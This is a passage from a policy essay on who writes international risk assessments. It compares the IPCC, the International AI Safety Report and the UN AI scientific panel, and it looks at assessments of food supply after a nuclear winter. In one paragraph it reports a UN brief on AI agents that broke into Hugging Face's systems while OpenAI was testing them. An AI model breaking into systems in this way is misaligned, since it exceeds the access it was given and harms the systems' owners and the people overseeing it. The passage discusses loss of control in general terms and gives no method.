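| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Helping Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica apply an OECD framework for new critical risks | $60,000–250,000 |
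| Persuading Brazil to plan for a collapse in food production | $50,000–85,000 |
| A biosecurity workshop and training materials in Mexico | $38,000–78,000 |

Even the cheapest versions would have cost $148,000 in total, so $55,000 would have paid for either the Brazilian or the Mexican project but not both. It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded.

ORCG had its own staff, languages and contacts, but its donors, like the Degrees Initiative, still strongly influenced what its researchers could study. A regional centre needs some money that isn't tied to existing priorities if it is to bring new ones into existential-risk research.

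### Kenya and the United Nations

In Nairobi, the ILINA Program trains and supports African researchers, mainly in AI safety and governance. The programme addresses the worry about competence more directly than ORCG's policy work does, because it tries to increase the number of qualified people. Its focus on AI also follows the field's existing emphasis. A young programme could keep records of applicants who narrowly missed a place, so that someone can later compare them with its alumni.

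The UN disaster-risk office, which already works with every region, has taken up existential risk. Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed the field in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* for the office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations around the world. Both authors work at the Cambridge institute, and Lalitha Sundaram also contributed to Jehn's review. Sundaram and Mani thank staff at the UN office, the Council and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance for their support.

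So far this has done more to give established researchers a wider audience than to bring in new ones. The office could change that by asking some members of LA RED and Periperi U to write about global catastrophes. It has long worked with members of both on other reports.

### Which risks need regional knowledge

The argument that wider authorship makes assessments more accurate is much stronger for some risks than for others. It has little force for calculating an asteroid's orbit, for example, because the orbit is the same whether the astronomer works in Santiago or Arizona.

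A nuclear war or a very large volcanic eruption could put enough material into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and cool the planet for years. Climate modellers can estimate the cooling from anywhere, but what people would eat depends on local crops, grain stores, ports and politics.

For example, a study that ORCG lists among its 2024 papers found that a nuclear winter could cause famine in Argentina, but that if the country adapted its food system in time, it could feed itself and still export significant amounts of food to its neighbours. Agronomists elsewhere could work out much of this, but they would be less able to judge whether an Argentine government would allow exports while voters feared hunger, or whether farmers would change crops on official advice. Malawi depends heavily on maize and has much less to export, so it would need a different plan and different authors.

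Cremer and Kemp point out that a volcanic eruption well below the size that Ord considers could still be catastrophic if it set off a chain of failures in critical infrastructure. Finding the weak points requires people who know the ports, power lines and shipping routes near the volcano.

Biological risks depend partly on local conditions. A virus has the same properties in every country, but a laboratory's safety depends on its staff, funding and regulators. In ORCG's survey, Latin American professionals prioritized training and stronger regulation, and reported a lack of money and government support. A foreign expert could easily propose a safety standard that few laboratories in the region could afford to meet.

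Research on food and resilience is therefore where the field could gain most from regional authors, but its authorship is also among the most concentrated. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group wrote most of the documents in that cluster, and many of the field's most prolific authors belong to it. The group has done much to establish the subject, partly through its work with ORCG. But ORCG had no money for some projects, including the Brazilian food project, which would have needed regional knowledge at every stage.

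## AI risk assessments and their panels

AI, a leading subject of existential-risk research, now has two international assessments. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Most of the safety report's writers are specialists in the United States and Britain, advised by nominees from 29 governments. The UN panel's 40 members come from every region and write its reports themselves.

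### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became chair of the report requested at the Bletchley Park summit. He names the IPCC as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, but the organisation behind the report is less international than the IPCC. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

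The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers, who work under the chair, and 24 senior advisers, who comment on a full draft. The table sorts them by their employer's country.

| Employer's country | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Britain | 11 | 4 |
| Other European countries | 5 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| Brazil and Chile | 0 | 2 |
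| Unclear | 3 | 2 |

Two-thirds of the writers have American or British employers. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, clearly works in a developing country. Measured by workplace, the team is almost certainly less international than AR1's, 11 per cent of which worked in the Global South. The list doesn't give citizenship, so this count may miss some writers' ties to developing countries.

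Bengio and colleagues describe several rounds of review, but they don't say how they recruited the writers or where a researcher in Nairobi, for example, could apply to write for the next edition.

Developing countries take part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mainly through its Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Fourteen of the countries are in Africa, Latin America or Asia (excluding Japan, Israel and Türkiye), but only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are African. Malawi has no nominee because the panel draws on the countries that Britain invited to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

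These nominees give technical feedback on a draft and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025), promote the findings in their own countries. Brazil's nominee in 2025 was a professor at the University of São Paulo, and Canada's was its chief science adviser. The writers have full discretion over the text, and governments do not approve it. This protects the report from deletions like those governments made to the IPCC's summary in Berlin. But a government that thinks the writers have misunderstood its country can only try to persuade them.

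The United States is not among the 29 countries with a nominee, although 11 of the writers work there. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each have a nominee, but no writer comes from an institution in any of the three. Outside reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and NASSCOM, India's software industry association. People in developing countries can therefore correct a draft, but very few help decide what goes into it.

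### An open call and a contested vote

The General Assembly established the UN panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel assesses research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses.

Governments had disagreed about how much control they should have over the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who had represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Experience with the IPCC's approval sessions partly supports both sides.

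The method of appointment also changed during the talks. Global Partners Digital (2025), which campaigns for human rights online, complained that one draft proposed an independent committee to help oversee appointments, but the next replaced it with a more state-centred process. In the end, the UN Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 names from an open call, and the General Assembly voted on it.

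The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The main criterion was outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. The selectors also considered interdisciplinary perspective, balance by region and gender, and the inclusion of people from developing countries. They gave "due consideration" to nominations from governments. The panel has no more than two members of any nationality.

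An open call avoids one of the IPCC's obstacles, which is that an inactive national office can keep people from being nominated. A Malawian computer scientist who tests chatbots in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, could have applied without anyone's permission. But only about one in 65 applicants succeeded, compared with one in six nominees for AR7, and with 40 places for 193 countries, most countries could not have a member. The UN's totals do not separate applicants by region, so they don't show whether Africans or Asians had a lower chance than others.

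The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

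Supporters raised the balance between rich and poor countries, which neither objection was about. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, called for those countries to be fairly included in shaping AI governance, and China wanted capacity building to be a core issue for the panel.

### Where the 40 members work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short profile. Fifteen members come from the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Ten come from the Asia-Pacific group, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Africa's share, 20 per cent, is higher than in AR7 and slightly above its share of the world's population. Relative to population, Asia is the most underrepresented region,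 as it is in the IPCC. This is hard to avoid because each nationality is limited to two members, so China and India could have at most four between them.

By nationality, 21 of the 40 come from the Global South (again counting Israel and Türkiye as Northern). But six of the 21 work mainly in Europe or North America. They include four of the eight Africans: Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is in Zurich, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso in Luxembourg, Rita Orji of Nigeria in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton. The other two, Hoda Heidari of Iran and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, work at American universities. Three more profiles don't make clear where the person mainly works.

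Between 12 and 15 members, or 30 to 38 per cent, work in the Global South, while 53 per cent are nationals of countries there. The gap is larger than in AR7, where the figures were 42 and 50 per cent. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda is the only member whose main job is clearly in one of the least developed countries, judging by the members' profiles.

Members who have moved abroad may still know a lot about their home countries, and Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But appointing someone at Princeton does less to strengthen institutions in poorer countries than appointing someone at Makerere. The nearest thing to a member in East Africa's private sector is Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Tadesse is evidently one of the four members who, by Oweke's count, work mainly for large American technology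 companies.

### The two AI bodies and the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate; the Bureau chooses | Governments nominate advisers, but not writers | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
| Balance rules | At least one and normally two or more developing-country authors per chapter | None given for writers; one adviser per participating country | Balance by region and gender; no more than two members per nationality |
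| Pay | None, but travel support for developing-country authors | Not given in the list of contributors | None |
| Government role | Approves the outline and every line of the summary | Nominees comment; no approval | No approval of findings |
| Time to publish | Five to seven years per cycle | About a year | Four months for the preliminary report; yearly reports after that |

The UN panel's balance rules apply to everyone who signs its reports, whereas the IPCC's minimum doesn't cover most of a chapter team. But the IPCC has far more places, with about 104 African authors in AR7. The UN panel has eight African members, who have to cover everything from farming to cybersecurity. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) predicted that the rules would bring more but not wholly equitable representation. It also warned that meeting in Geneva and New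 York could create financial, travel and visa barriers.

The members meet mainly online, which avoids some of those costs. They had to start work without agreed procedures. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, so the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules. In the IPCC, member governments decide the rules. At their first meeting on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel therefore has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, like an IPCC Working Group.

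Speed is an advantage in AI risk assessment. According to the UN panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. An assessment on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. But faster assessments get less review. Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for extensive checking, and that the UN panel's short thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

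### What the two reports cover

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and promised a full one in 2027, according to the panel's announcement (2026). In 46 pages before the references, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven areas: AI science, uses in fields such as health and farming, economics, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance. The safety report covers a narrower subject in about 150 pages. It discusses misuse (such as cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on jobs and human autonomy, followed by about 50 pages on managing the risks.

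The UN panel gives much more space to inequality between countries. It reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. It also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The panel argues that access to AI is not enough, because a country that relies on foreign models and data centres may have little control over how they work.

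It also explains why safety tests done in English can miss dangers elsewhere. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. A scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, so safeguards built for American users may not recognise it. The panel adds that most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-speaking settings. IPCC authors face a similar imbalance in the evidence they assess.

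In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while more than half do in some countries. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data essential, but no chapter has a section on it.

The two bodies had different instructions from the start, which helps explain why the more international group covered more of what matters to poorer countries, though geography may also have helped. The General Assembly asked for opportunities, risks and impacts, while the Bletchley governments wanted an assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The previous edition of the Bletchley governments' assessment had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026 the writers narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier, partly to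 complement the UN panel, and that decision was enough to exclude those subjects regardless of who the writers were.

The members' fields are another possible explanation. Sonia Livingstone, a British professor at the London School of Economics, is an expert on children's rights online, which the UN panel covers at some length. The panel's main source on the neglect of most of the world's languages is a study co-written by Anna Korhonen, a Finnish member at Cambridge. For the gap in African languages, the panel cites work by Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates. The subject does not follow simply from the member's nationality in any of these cases.

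The two groups also overlap. Bengio leads both, and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the UN panel. The panel also cites the safety report as evidence. To isolate the effect of geography, researchers would need drafts showing who proposed which passage. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, want the UN panel to publish records of its deliberations.

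Since July the panel has worked on both the risks of AI and how countries can benefit from it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its first thematic brief, published in September, on AI agents that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises another brief, which appeared in the network's library in November. That brief finds that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that tests developed with native speakers let them assess how systems perform in their own languages. The panel had included neither subject in the examples of future briefs it gave in July. The first brief responded to an event, and the second is close to what China had asked for in February.

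### What researchers from developing countries find missing

Members from developing countries have argued for more than better representation in reports. *Putting humans at the centre*, by Lennon and Mohamed, reports that El-Assady wants a "public digital infrastructure" that would give anyone who wants to develop AI the resources to do so. She also wants models to reflect more cultures and languages. The UN panel's report supports the second aim with a good deal of evidence but covers shared infrastructure in less depth.

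Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, is mostly favourable but makes a similar complaint. It praises the panel for treating the Global South as more than a recipient of technology. But it says the panel's report has too little on public computing power and data, on the electricity, water and minerals that AI consumes, and on how governments should adjust taxes and social security if AI weakens workers' bargaining power. It also calls for more attention to open models, which local developers can adapt. China has a commercial interest in promoting open models because its companies make many of the leading ones, but this doesn't make the models less useful to developers in countries such as Uganda.

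The UN panel suggests that coalitions of countries might pool computing power and money, perhaps through a proposed Global Fund on AI. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, in Tech Policy Press, doubts that this would bring independence, because a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, thinks the panel is well placed to help all countries engage with AI on an equal footing. The panel's mandate includes improving capacity-building efforts, but the panel has no power to fund them.

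The panel's priorities may also reflect those of its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network, a foundation whose wealth comes from the technology industry. The Fudan commentary accepts that Northern funding is realistic but warns that it should not bring in only the donors' agendas. Tucker and colleagues, who work in Sweden, object that the panel does not disclose the amounts or conditions of these donations, or its members' individual interests. They also think the panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research of some of its best-known members.

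Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence that donors have captured the panel. However, Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September. Ahmed had reported close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they are a reason to publish each member's interests. Balance by nationality offers little protection, because a company or foundation can fund researchers from any country.

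The panel also says little about its own disagreements. According to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), Ressa told reporters that members had evident differences but found a shared language in science. The report says only that members broadly agree and need not endorse every point. Readers cannot tell whether, for example, the member from Uganda disagreed with a colleague at Google DeepMind about what to put first. Adopting the IPCC's rule that authors must record a scientifically valid minority view would be more useful than adding another seat for a poorer country.

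### Whether breadth weakens technical depth

Some critics worry that the UN panel is too broad. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, points out that members are unpaid and that scientists in the Global South may already be short of time and money. The institute fears that this will make good representation difficult and lower the quality of the research. It also suspects that the UN cares more about spreading AI's benefits than about getting the best science on safety.

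The experience of IPCC authors supports the worry about unpaid work. A lecturer at Makerere with a full teaching load has less time for the panel than a research director at Meta, whose employer may be glad to have someone on it. This is a reason to pay members or their universities for the time, but not evidence that the UN had to appoint weak candidates. With 65 applicants for every place, a shortage of qualified people seems unlikely overall.

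A shortage in particular specialities is more plausible. Very few people have tested the most capable models for dangerous behaviour, and most work for a small number of companies and institutes. The safety report could draw many of its 33 writers from that group. A panel of 40 that must also cover schools, farming, labour markets and children's rights has room for only a few such people. The preliminary report covers technical safeguards in much less detail than the safety report, which is more useful for readers who need that detail.

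The difference in detail is still weak evidence against wide recruitment. The UN panel had four months to cover seven subjects, and its text shows signs of haste. For example, the disclaimer describes agreement among members as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Forty specialists from California would also have produced a thin report under those conditions. The full report in 2027 will be a fairer test, especially if the panel forms working groups and brings in outside experts, as its mandate allows. Those experts could include people from countries without a member on the panel, such as the computer scientist who tests chatbots in Chichewa.

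## Which practices could transfer

The UN's AI panel adopted some of the IPCC's practices, such as paired chairs and regional balance, but not government approval. A practice's success in a new field depends on whether that field meets the conditions that made it work in climate science. Two possible assessments are useful test cases because they differ in almost every relevant way. One would cover how people could feed themselves during a nuclear winter or similar cooling after a huge volcanic eruption. The other would cover how people might lose control of advanced AI, with systems acting against their operators' wishes and nobody able to reliably stop them.

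| Condition | Food supply after a volcanic or nuclear winter | Losing control of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large published literature | Large on farming and trade, small on nuclear winter | Growing fast, often outside peer-reviewed journals |
| Regional variation in harm | Very large | Probably small in how control fails, larger in how well countries could respond |
| Evidence open to outsiders | Mostly, except some weapons research | A few companies hold much of it |
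| Trained people in many countries | Yes for farming and disasters, few for the climate simulations | Few |
| Time to deliberate | Years | Months |
| Governments that want a shared text | Many, but not Britain, France or Russia | Many, but not the United States |

Part of the food assessment is already under way. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. The panel covers seven fields, including agriculture, and its report is due in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

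The harm would depend on the size of the war and on the country. In the simulations in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, annual maize production falls by 7 per cent after a small regional nuclear war and by 80 per cent after a global one, and takes 7 to 12 years to recover. Argentina has better prospects than maize-dependent Malawi. *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, after the larger war, Argentina would produce only 1,500 kilocalories per person a day if nobody adapted. If farmers moved their crops, built simple greenhouses and grew seaweed, and people ate the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, the country could produce 7,800 to 14,000, or three to six times what its own population needs.

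For AI, the main difficulty is limited evidence. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies own much of the newest data on what the best systems can do and how people use them. Forecasts are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI catastrophes researchers most want to predict have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented.

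Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who generally agreed that important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should prompt an update, and that a fixed calendar was not enough. The UN panel's brief on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face was an update of this kind.

### Choosing authors and chairs

A balance rule works only if enough suitable people are nominated. Only half of developing-country focal points nominated anyone for AR4, compared with over 90 per cent of developed-country ones, according to Hughes (2025) in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, written for people designing a panel on drug-resistant infections. A new body should therefore not depend on national offices alone. The nuclear-war panel took nominations from governments and also held a public call.

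The IPCC's minimum of one or two developing-country authors per chapter would be far too low for some chapters of the food assessment. Most authors for a chapter on southern African harvests should work in southern Africa, which has plenty of agronomists and disaster specialists. The nuclear-war panel has 21 members for seven fields, or about three per field, so it can't cover the world's farming regions without outside help.

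A balance rule would do much less for the chapter on how far the planet would cool. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a contribution that the nuclear-war panel invited, warns that a few researchers produced most of the climate studies and that many of those studies use the same simulation data. Authors from 20 countries who all relied on that data would share its errors. Jehn recommends that several groups run the same scenarios on different climate models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) also recommends such comparisons. A modelling team in Brazil or India would add more by running its own simulation than by reviewing someone else's.

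The technical chapters of an AI assessment have a similar problem, because few people have tested the most capable models for signs that they might escape control. A strict geographical quota for these chapters could add people who have never had access to the evidence. Authors' employers may matter more than their nationalities, since two people at the same company have probably seen the same tests and share the same financial interests. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would bar anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main committee, but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20.

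Geography matters more in assessing what countries could do if control failed. A government might need to disconnect an AI system that its hospitals depend on and that runs in a data centre abroad. Someone who has worked in a Kenyan or Peruvian ministry will know more about that than a specialist in San Francisco. The case for wide authorship also goes beyond local knowledge. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the UN panel's evidence could be the only frame of reference for countries without AI research of their own. Those countries have good reason to want someone on the team who will question its assumptions on their behalf.

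The choice of authors may matter more for AI than for climate. Journals have already filtered much of what IPCC authors read, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that those writing the International AI Safety Report have to judge many sources for themselves.

Either field could easily pair a co-chair from a developed country with one from a developing country, but the two share power only if both have staff. Hughes concludes that unequal staffing in the IPCC let the scientific outlook and research networks of developed-country co-chairs dominate the reports. The UN's AI panel has avoided part of this problem because UN bodies, not the co-chairs' governments, provide its staff. But Bengio, one of the co-chairs, also has the safety report's secretariat, and his counterpart, Ressa, has no comparable second team.

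The nuclear-war panel has a single chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto Kramis. A food assessment could pair a climate modeller with a specialist on food imports and split the staff between their institutions, so that climate simulations don't take up most of the report.

### Money for travel, research and networks

Travel money would help the food assessment, because many agronomists have done good research but can't afford to attend meetings. An AI researcher at a university in Uganda may be in the same position, but travel money would not let her see a company's test results or rerun the tests.

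The IPCC once solved a milder version of this problem. For AR4, the staff of Working Group I persuaded several publishers to give its authors free access to journals, according to Hughes. An AI assessment could seek a similar agreement with AI companies that gave authors everywhere secure access to models and enough computing power to test them. This would require more trust than sharing journal articles, so the companies would probably want to limit what authors could publish. Without some such agreement, paying for travel would let developing-country authors attend meetings, but they would have little to contribute on the central question.

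Funded regional research takes years, so its results have to stay useful for years. Research on food meets this condition well. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants of economies' food supply robustness* (2026) simulates failed harvests with public production and trade figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and American data on stocks. It converts crops into calories and defines a country's net supply as

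Q = P + I − E

where P is production, I is imports and E is exports. A country that suffers a shock uses its stocks first, and the model assumes that countries under stress put their own food security ahead of trade. Suppose a country produces 90 units of food, imports 20 and exports 10, which leaves it with 100. If its harvest falls by a third and its suppliers stop selling, it will have only 60 plus whatever is in store, even if it bans exports.

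Anyone with an internet connection can do this calculation for Malawi, but national totals don't show which districts would run out first or how much maize families keep at home. The Argentine study had similar limits. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues chose Argentina partly by using international indexes of political stability and supply chains, and none of the researchers worked at an Argentine institution.

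Basic measurements are missing too. Nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and Jehn reports that the first growth-chamber trials, at Pennsylvania State University and the food charity ALLFED, are not finished. Researchers in Malawi could run trials on the maize varieties local farmers plant. A hydrologist who studies floods there could estimate how much irrigation might replace lost rain. Grants of about $200,000 per team, the amount AIACC paid, would probably cover much of this work.

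Events could overtake such a programme before it produces results. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues cite an estimate that the annual chance of a nuclear war that would block sunlight is about 1 per cent. On that very uncertain figure, there is about a 4 per cent chance that such a war would start before a four-year programme finished. By the time a four-year study of how today's AI models behave was finished, companies would almost certainly have replaced those models.

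Regional research on AI should therefore concentrate on things that change more slowly than the models, such as which banks and power companies in a country depend on foreign AI services, how long they could operate without those services, and whether any official has the legal power to cut the connection.

Regional networks depend on stable funding, and their research gets used when officials know the researchers. For work on food, these networks already exist and could add a new subject at little cost. The Argentine study appeared in a Latin American journal of disaster-risk research. The foreword to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* noted that Argentina's national disaster plan did not cover the threat and invited the organisation to join an official advisory council. Members of LA RED or Periperi U could approach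 their own governments in the same way.

The nearest equivalents for AI are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. By August 2024, ten countries and the European Union had committed to founding one. Pouget and colleagues describe these countries as mainly wealthy and suggest that others could share regional institutes. An institute in Nairobi that served East Africa might keep a team of testers together longer than a single university could, but it would need the same access to models as the British institute.

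The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a cheaper option, in which national governments collect most of the data and the UN compiles it, much as the World Health Organization monitors epidemics. This would suit the food assessment, because agriculture ministries know the size of their countries' harvests and grain stores, but it would work badly for loss of control, because most governments have no data on it.

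### Comments from governments

Written comments help countries with few authors if someone in the ministry has time to read the draft. According to Hughes, reviewing a draft also builds expertise inside a government and makes officials feel that the result is partly theirs.

A food assessment could make the task much easier by sending each government a few questions, such as how much grain the state holds, which ports handle most of its imports, and whether ministers could ban exports without a vote. A small ministry could answer these in a day, and the answers would be more useful to the authors than general remarks on a thousand-page draft.

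The nuclear-war panel has a mandate to seek local and regional views. At an April 2026 consultation in New York on the panel's work, participants asked for contributions from affected communities, Indigenous people and younger researchers (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). A farmers' organisation in Zambia could take part more cheaply by submitting written contributions like Jehn's.

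Companies will often submit the best-prepared comments on an AI assessment. Morse and colleagues want an industry council and a civil-society council to discuss drafts of the annual report, and would let either council add a footnote if its members all agreed. This would give the authors information they lack, but it would also give large developers a regular opportunity to argue for milder wording. The body should publish every comment and the authors' reply, as the IPCC does, so that researchers can check whose requests succeeded.

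Governments can also supply data and comment on drafts without having to approve the final report. They do this for the UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, and the General Assembly then acknowledges the committee's reports. Pouget and colleagues think this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. The model would suit the parts of a food assessment about crops and climate.

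### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) then set out a plan for a panel that would circulate validated research and build agreement on the most important risks. Its seven authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Their support might have made it easier to get data from companies, but a panel designed by industry leaders would have had to work hard to show its independence from them.

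Pouget and colleagues doubted that one body could be fast, rigorous and widely representative at once, so they proposed two. The UN would produce broad reports every few years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. A separate group of independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI.

The safety report roughly matches the second of these proposals. The UN did not adopt the first, since governments do not approve its panel's findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

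Bommasani would rely on scientists instead, through NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bommasani suggests online participation for those who cannot get visas, but participants who already work in AI would probably still come mostly from the countries where the field is concentrated. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends financially on the AI industry.

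Some opponents reject the model altogether. When Schmidt endorsed an IPCC for AI, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, responded that the IPCC's reports had attracted wide criticism. Others think the comparison is misleading even if the IPCC has done well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals for AI institutions, lists two common objections, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that countries do not agree on what the risks are.

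The IPCC's slowness is also part of its value. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hundreds of scientists come to a shared understanding while they write the reports, and that climate negotiators seldom question a summary once governments have agreed on it. AI tools could shorten the reading and drafting, and Buck and colleagues expect some developing-country authors to find even basic help with translation and writing transformative. But software that summarised the literature in an afternoon would skip the years of argument that led people to accept the conclusions.

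The objections about speed and evidence are strong reasons not to copy the IPCC's timetable or its reliance on journals. They are much weaker reasons to reject open calls, published comments or paying for people to take part, none of which requires a seven-year cycle.

### Whether governments should approve the findings

Some people working on AI also argue that approving a report gives governments ownership of it. Morse and colleagues want a council of 40 elected member states to approve the UN's yearly AI report, and expect this to increase the report's effect on policy. To avoid the IPCC's deadlocks, they would replace consensus with a two-thirds vote. The experts' wording would stand unless 27 of the 40 states agreed to change it, and any state could record its dissent in a footnote.

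Under this rule, neither the United States nor China could rewrite a finding alone. But the whole report would also need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. A footnote alone might weaken a finding if it came from the government that regulates the companies concerned.

Critics of government approval expect rival powers to use it against each other or to protect their own companies. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought a body modelled on the IPCC would face political and commercial pressure to understate the risks. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, so it is unlikely to support yearly negotiations over the wording of statements about American companies. Approval also binds governments less than its supporters hope. Governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then disputed whether to welcome it.

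For loss of control, the critics of government approval currently have the better case. An approval session would take too long for this subject, and the states whose cooperation matters most would be the most likely to object. Governments could still help choose the questions and could publish formal replies to the answers. If the main AI powers later wanted a common text, perhaps as the basis for an agreement, approval would be worth trying on a short statement of test results.

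Approval is more useful for food, because the number of deaths would depend heavily on what governments did about trade. Jehn compares two studies of nuclear winter. One assumed that trade would stop and people would adapt little, and it found that famine could kill more people than the war itself. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) assumed that trade would continue and people would adapt rapidly. Jehn reads it as implying that most and perhaps all of those famine deaths could be prevented.

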